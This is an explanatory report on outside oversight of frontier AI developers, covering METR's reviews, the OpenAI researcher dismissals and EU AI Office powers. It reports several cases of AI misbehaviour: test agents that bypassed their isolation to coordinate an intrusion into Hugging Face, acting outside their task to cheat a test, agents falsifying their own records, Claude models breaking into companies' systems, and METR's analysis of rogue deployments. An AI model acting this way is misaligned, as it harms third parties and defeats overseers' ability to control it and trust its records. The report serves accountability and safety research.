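METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) started from METR's own questions rather than a company-written document. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

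METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to detect and stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

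None of the four companies could veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The lack of a veto was a clear improvement on the review of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic could have blocked in the same month that the four-company assessment ended.

Any participant could leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. The public therefore cannot tell whether the four named companies were the only ones to start. An absent company might have refused, left partway through or never been invited. The option to leave also gave each company some influence while it stayed, because a reviewer has a reason to avoid provoking a company that can leave without public notice.

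METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and its own judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The text also doesn't note the removal of some colourful supporting details, because METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

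METR still stands by its findings. Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, and nothing suggests that METR wrote anything it believed to be false. However, the pressures it describes all work in the companies' favor, so the published report is probably somewhat more favorable to them than one by equally well-informed people who never had to deal with them again. Insiders also cannot use the report to learn whether their own employer is worse than the others, because METR deliberately avoided that comparison.

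A commenter on the summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That imbalance may be shrinking. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that leaders of several major AI companies had signed an accord at the White House committing them to use independent external auditors. A company that has promised to use an auditor is worse off if a respected one quits, though it may be able to find a more accommodating replacement.

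### How far this is from a full audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a much more demanding practice, in which outside experts with deep and secure access verify companies' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against relevant standards. Several METR staff are among the paper's many contributors, so the proposal is partly METR's view of where its work should lead.

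The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence they justify:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the peak of practice at the time, and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the whole company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
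- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require methods that do not exist yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's first review of Anthropic fits the description of AAL-1 well. It covered Anthropic's argument about a small group of models and depended on a checklist that Anthropic filled in. The Frontier Risk Report examined companies instead of single models, which is a feature of AAL-2, but it still drew much of its evidence from what the companies chose to provide. The 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data came closer to AAL-2.

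In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier company. He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. More access can make this worse, because an outsider who may read everything still has to choose what to read. A tip from an employee would help with that choice, much as Erika Cheung's complaint may have helped inspectors find the right machine at Theranos.

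Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs, and to work under standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. A silent exit would be hard to reconcile with such terms. METR is more financially independent than some of the alternatives. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess.

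Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies. At present, a reader who doubts one of METR's judgements has no such body to turn to and usually cannot see the evidence.

### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

Anthropic's own rules require outside review in only a few cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, states that the company aims to submit its risk reports to credible and independent outsiders. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's third edition required such review only when the model was both "highly capable" and the subject of a report that Anthropic judged it had "significantly redacted".

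Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, has been able to "request" an external review of a risk report, according to Anthropic's summary of the change. The trust may not be able to compel one. It must also approve the company's choice of reviewer, and this power could matter more in practice because it makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly reviewer.

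"Highly capable" is a high bar. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reached double its earlier pace and the automation of research was a plausible cause of much of the increase.

METR's November estimate comes close to that second description, but it covers well-specified tasks and compares one year with the year before. The policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and to the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether these differences matter, and therefore whether an outside review becomes compulsory.

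## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissed OpenAI researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. METR's reviews of Anthropic had mostly assessed how likely a disaster was. This time, METR had to establish what had already happened, using records and witnesses that OpenAI controlled. About five weeks after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed its main technical contact for the investigation and two of his colleagues.

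### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms, which the two sides settled on 29 July. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed, such as how the agents had reasoned, whether they had worked together and whether they had hidden what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

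METR had asked for much more the day before, in a proposal for investigating such incidents. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

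The investigators got the narrower kind of access at OpenAI. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI said it had made unavailable to its own researchers too. They also had to ask for each dataset, because they could not search the company's infrastructure themselves.

METR took no payment. Its analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, so the investigators depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence.

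The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, METR's investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back to clear these up. In their second draft, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 after allowing for overlap.

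The third visit corrected at least one misreading. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

METR could also test whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If transcripts had been missing for the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten searches would have failed. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a better check than the assurance checklist METR had used with Anthropic, which relied on the company's answers, though OpenAI still supplied the messages.

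The repeat visits suggest that a reviewer who can publish the limits of the evidence has some bargaining power, because a company that expects readers to learn about a gap has a reason to fill it first. But METR could use this power only for gaps within the scope it had agreed to.

### What METR could and could not establish

Hugging Face had already counted about 17,600 automated actions against its systems over two and a half days. OpenAI's records let METR describe the agents behind them. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but took part because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test.

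Some of the agents had also tampered with their own records, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Those it noticed were all small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to question records that the company handed over in good faith.

Nobody could have read all the material in six days. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and a million of them is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public OpenAI model behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers.

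These assistants made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. One described an attacking agent's action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice any assistant lying, but was not confident that it would have. Using a different company's model might have reduced the risk that the assistants would side with the agents they were studying, though OpenAI might not have allowed such a model to read its data.

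Of the four kinds of claim that a check might establish, METR's investigation dealt almost entirely with whether an event happened. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so METR could not say whether the company had been careless. It also excluded

- how the behaviour arose in training,
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,
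- whether they had attacked targets other than Hugging Face, and
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The last of these exclusions soon looked important. In the following weeks, reporters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also interfered with a German-language wiki, an Australian government health site and the websites of US government agencies. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that allegation. METR had said openly that it did not examine the wider pattern, but someone who read only its report could easily have thought the Hugging Face attack was an isolated incident.

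### The argument over the terms

METR stood by its conclusions and defended the arrangement as a good precedent. But it acknowledged, as it had in the Frontier Risk Report, that its need for good relations with companies had influenced its judgement calls. This time it was also wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

One critic praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates an air accident, and suggested that if companies would not offer this voluntarily, the law should require it after incidents above a certain severity.

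METR had a good reason to accept the terms, since the public would otherwise have learned less. But that reason also supports the critic's law, because an investigator who has to worry about being invited back cannot be as blunt as one who can return without asking.

OpenAI's redactions do not seem to have changed the main findings. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. However, OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. Readers can probably rely more on the report's counts, which METR tried to validate, than on its warm description of OpenAI's cooperation.

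### Three dismissals

On 12 September Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea, and that OpenAI would do it. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord on outside audits. Two days after that, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to the chronology in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). The dismissals became public on 1 October. Koch runs AIWI and firmly sides with the researchers.

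All three had worked on safety or alignment, and Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Korbak, the main technical contact for METR and Redwood, says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
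- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and says she could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

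On 8 October the dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had kept board members and top executives informed about their outside contacts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, Wang had notified the executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, 2026).

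In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outside specialists. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what they could safely do.

OpenAI answered the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, and that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It also told NPR, in a report that KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its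 policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader said in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

### What neither side has proved

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipient or the rule, so outsiders have very little to examine in its accusation, much as with Jacob Coxon's warning. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding these details. Employers often keep personnel matters private, and describing a leaked secret can reveal it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi suggests that OpenAI may also be avoiding embarrassment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed earlier, says the company told him exactly which action cost him his job, and Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse.

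The researchers have not proved that OpenAI dismissed them for their views either. All three had recently expressed alarm in public, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. Their prominence makes retaliation plausible. But more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the July letter about pacing development, and nothing suggests that OpenAI dismissed the signatories as a group. The researchers also have not published messages that would let others judge whether their contacts with outsiders followed the rules, perhaps because publishing them could breach confidentiality.

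Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less critical of the company. To find out whether that happened, an outsider would need the messages, the policies in force when the employees sent them, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar violations, which even its full investigation file might not include.

METR presumably knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment. Its silence is not evidence for either side, because METR may be bound by confidentiality and also depends on OpenAI for access. In late November, Mowshowitz still treated it as an open question whether the dismissals were justified.

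### Why the uncertainty matters to an auditor

METR's investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and heard things that would have been hard to learn from the transcripts. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily. Several said the models had been improvising unauthorised ways to communicate since at least May, before the period METR was examining. METR could report these remarks but could not follow them up, because they concerned questions outside its scope.

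A cautious employee might have left both out. An auditor cannot ask for a record without knowing it exists, and staff often mention such records in passing. They are less likely to do so if they think they could be fired for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee knows 100 facts relevant to an audit. The company is willing to share 90 of them with the auditor and has good reason to withhold the other ten. If the rules are clear, the auditor gets all 90. If they are vague, the employee may be sure that 55 are allowed and five are forbidden, but unsure about the remaining 40, of which 35 are allowed. An employee who fears dismissal will share only the 55. The auditor loses 35 facts that the company never meant to withhold, and the company's secrets are no safer than under clear rules.

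The facts that insiders are unsure they can share may also be the most useful. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's staff had shared sensitive material before the redactions because the review allowed them to. If they had withheld it out of caution, METR would have reached its conclusions without it and might never have known what was missing.

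This effect exists even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals, because its remaining employees have not seen a public explanation precise enough to show them what to avoid. Korbak's case is especially awkward because his job was to talk to the auditor. Another employee asked to be a technical contact could reasonably wonder whether an answer that helped METR today would look like a leak two months later.

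It is unknown how much caution the dismissals have caused. The researchers say that former colleagues are afraid to speak, and Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the case. They may be afraid, but they may also be following ordinary company policy or think that OpenAI was right.

An employee could ask Third Opinion, for example, at what point answering an authorised evaluator would normally breach confidentiality. An employment lawyer could give a general answer. But OpenAI's own policy would determine the answer in the employee's case, and the employee might not be allowed to show it to an expert.

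### "Employee-like access" in practice

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. The principles include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when a finding would help someone attack a system, but it can also let a company announce the solution before the public hears about the problem.

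The dismissed researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to break with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors would get access to some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on their task. OpenAI's staff could discuss the work with them.

The access is still much narrower than an employee's. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They can suggest employees to talk to, but can talk only to those OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors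 can read Slack, where staff discuss their daily work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff.

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo disclosed these terms in an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data is unfavourable.

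METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR chooses its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has about six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that the company uses only internally. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and an insider's knowledge might be most useful for that check.

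Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised far more, and says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has not said when the pilot would turn into the access Altman described, though a pilot is a reasonable way to start, especially when outsiders will be handling some of the company's most valuable secrets.

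Anthropic went further in October by giving the six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessment staff have. The researchers can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

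| | METR at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Seven questions about one incident, within dates OpenAI set | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Who may talk to the reviewers? | Researchers METR asked to speak to; nine did in some depth | Employees OpenAI has approved | Employees generally, with the company's encouragement |
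| What can the company remove? | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Information in limited categories |

Anthropic's policy avoids much of the uncertainty in Korbak's case because employees who already know how to talk to colleagues need few new rules. Its value depends on what happens when someone tells METR something the company would have preferred to keep quiet. No dispute over such a disclosure has become public.

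### METR's separate investigation at Anthropic

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, after a mistake gave the models access to the open internet. It found these cases by checking 141,006 test sessions, but it had missed some sessions. When it checked those, it found a fourth incident, from January, which it announced on 9 September.

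Anthropic engaged METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks, extendable if both sides agreed. Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Both terms address weaknesses in the OpenAI investigation. Earlier transcripts could show whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, and staff can cite the explicit permission if a manager later objects.

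METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project. Eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended in early November, but the work may have started later or needed an extension. Anthropic's terms as written look better than the ones OpenAI set in July, but so far only OpenAI's have led to a published account of an incident.

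### Making it safer to answer

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A useful rule would name the evaluators, list the subjects staff can discuss without asking permission, and specify who decides doubtful cases and how quickly. It could also bar punishment for answering an authorised evaluator's question in good faith.

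Clear rules can still be restrictive. OpenAI's November terms set out fairly precisely what will happen to unapproved employees if they approach Apollo, which may well deter them. A company also interprets its own rules. OpenAI already says it forgives good-faith mistakes, but it decides which mistakes qualify. And no list can anticipate everything that comes up in an investigation, particularly when the investigators are looking for something nobody expected.

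Companies have good reason to object to very permissive rules, because METR works with several competitors. A training method that an OpenAI employee mentions to METR could in principle reach someone who later works at Anthropic. METR's confidentiality levels reduce that risk only if people follow them. A company could reasonably bar staff from discussing a few narrow subjects, such as unpublished training methods, while letting them speak freely about incidents, test results and warnings that managers ignored. Some incidents will still be impossible to explain without describing the training.

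Private interviews would help when an employee is allowed to answer but unwilling to do so in front of a manager. METR contacted some Anthropic employees privately during its 2025 review. But privacy is hard to preserve when few people know the subject. If a report contains a detail that only three of nine interviewed researchers could have known, the company can narrow its suspicion to those three.

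Staff can also be wrong, and a company should have a chance to correct a false statement before it appears in print. This is the best argument for OpenAI's rule that either it must confirm what employees say or Apollo must establish it independently. But asking OpenAI for confirmation may reveal who made the statement. An auditor can avoid this by treating the interview as a lead and looking for records that establish the same fact. It can also request more than it needs, for example a month of test results instead of the one result the employee mentioned, so that the request doesn't identify the source. This works only if the auditor has broad access to records and time to read them, and METR had little of either in July.

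A direct line would let staff contact the auditor without waiting for an interview. The investigators at OpenAI sensibly asked to speak to people working on the incident, but someone on another team might have known about an earlier warning. A direct line might also attract workplace grievances, rumours and secrets with no bearing on safety, so the auditor would need clear limits on what it would accept and people to sort through the messages. Companies may say that employees should raise problems internally first, so that someone can fix them quickly. That is fair for ordinary problems, but less so when the concern is how managers responded to the last report.

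An employee who uses such a line would have uncertain legal protection. A report is a protected disclosure, for which the law forbids retaliation, only if its content and recipient qualify. The exemption in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act would not normally cover disclosures to an auditor, just as it does not cover disclosures to a Third Opinion expert. Unless another law applies, an employee who gives METR a trade secret is relying on the company's permission. A written promise not to retaliate would help, especially if it were part of the employment contract and an independent arbitrator could enforce it. Without such a promise, an employee who has evidence the company wants to keep from the auditor may be safer taking it to a lawyer or a public authority.

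## The EU AI Office's inspection powers and reporting channel

In Europe, an insider can report evidence about a frontier model to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. These models can handle many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

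The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Unlike METR, the AI Office can demand evidence that they have done so and penalise a company that refuses.

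### What the AI Office can demand

The formal powers over models have applied since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to bring some older models into line. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main ones:

| Power | What it allows | Use announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demanding documents and other information from a company | Requests to more than 30 companies |
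| Evaluation | Testing a model, or appointing independent experts to test it | None |
| Measures | Requiring a company to correct a failing or reduce a risk, or in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

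An evaluation is the nearest equivalent to an inspection of a model. The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to conduct one if the company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can then require a company to open up the model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure it runs on. Evaluators can get as much access to the model as any employee has, or more. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

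On paper, the AI Office has more access than METR had at OpenAI in July 2026, when METR could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the Office's access is to the model, and evaluating a model may reveal little about managers' decisions. METR's researchers at Anthropic can use the company's internal tools and talk to its staff, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions interviews with employees.

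In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office the power to question staff, but this power applies to AI systems (products such as chatbots), not to the underlying models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, lets officials enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. The power mainly covers systems a company has built on its own model and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Officials may use what they find only to enforce the AI Act, which might still let them use it in a case about the model.

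The AI Office's inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. A company's sales or research office in Dublin or Paris may hold few records about a model trained in California. Unlike the inspectors at Theranos, the AI Office would mostly have to ask a frontier developer to send the files.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about the safety and security of models, how companies monitor them after release, and independent external evaluations, while the other asked about copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, so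 the safety questions may have reached only a few.

The requests followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission did not name the companies it wrote to, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that both were among them.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead. When the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system, the company may decline to answer and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. But a company that provides a model can be fined for not answering, according to Christoph.

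The AI Office prefers to hold informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", before it uses these powers. In March, an official complained that larger companies had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The August requests suggest that the office will go beyond talking when it can. The office has not made public what it learned from them. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to give details, although the Commission cites the information it has obtained as proof that the rules work (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

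The law's reach before a model's release is also disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. That would probably cover an attack on a European website. It is less clear that it would cover an alarming result in a model that never left the laboratory, which an insider is more likely to know about. The Commission's guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, gives some support to a broader reading, because companies must notify the Commission while they are still developing one of the most advanced models.

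American law can also hinder EU testing. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders, and an EU official admitted this could happen again.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Most leading developers try to show that they comply with the AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Under the code, they should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. A company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for outside evaluators and found nobody suitable.

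This is closer to an audit than an inspection, because the company chooses the evaluator. When the Commission orders an evaluation, it chooses the experts itself. It must consider any contracts they have had with the company, or with other AI providers, over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act also created a scientific panel through which outside specialists can formally prompt the AI Office to act. The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. The members listed in the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Miles Brundage, who led the proposal on frontier AI auditing, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI.

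The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model

- poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or
- meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, for example because of the computing power its developer used to train it.

ai-act-law.eu reproduces what an alert must contain: a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts, and the panel's reasons. More than half the members have to back it. With 60 members that means 31, however many take part, so if only 40 vote, the alert needs 78% of them. The panel can make this easier by adopting a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing.

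The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. The Office can also close the alert without doing any of these. If it first asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives.

A Third Opinion expert has no such route, but also needs much less evidence. "If a company did X, that would be serious" can be a useful answer to an insider. It would be a poor alert, because the panel has to name a company and describe facts. Panel members need to know for themselves that the company did X, and the people who know that mostly work for the company.

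The panel can seek company documents if at least a third of its members authorise the request. The rapporteur, a member the Commission has appointed for a task, then makes the request, and the AI Office decides whether the documents are necessary and whether the request respects trade secrets. If the Office agrees and the company sends the documents, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors can read them. An alert based on those documents would therefore need the votes of at least 28 members who had not read them.

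The panel can also hold public hearings, but these are little use to an insider who wants to stay anonymous, because the Commission publishes who takes part. A panel member such as Wijk may already know relevant facts from METR's work, but confidentiality terms with a company could prevent him from including them in an alert.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models, and met in person for the first time on 23 November. The Commission has not announced any alert. The panel was not necessarily being timid, because the AI Office already knew about the summer's incidents and had sent requests about safety, so an alert would have added little. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the office had overlooked or was reluctant to pursue.

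### The anonymous inbox

An insider can also report directly to the AI Office without going through the panel. The office's whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving their name. The office's separate complaints tool, which is open to a wider public, requires a name and contact details.

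The AI Office's reporting channel works much like Third Opinion's, but the insider can name the company and describe exactly what happened, and the staff who read the report can demand the company's records. The AI Office is supposed to tell the insider within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

When the tool opened, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has also covered these reports. The directive, which each member state applies through its own law, protects people who report breaches of EU law they learned about through their work, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It forbids dismissal, demotion and other retaliation, and an employer that treats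 a whistleblower this way must prove it had another reason. It also overrides a confidentiality agreement if the person reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

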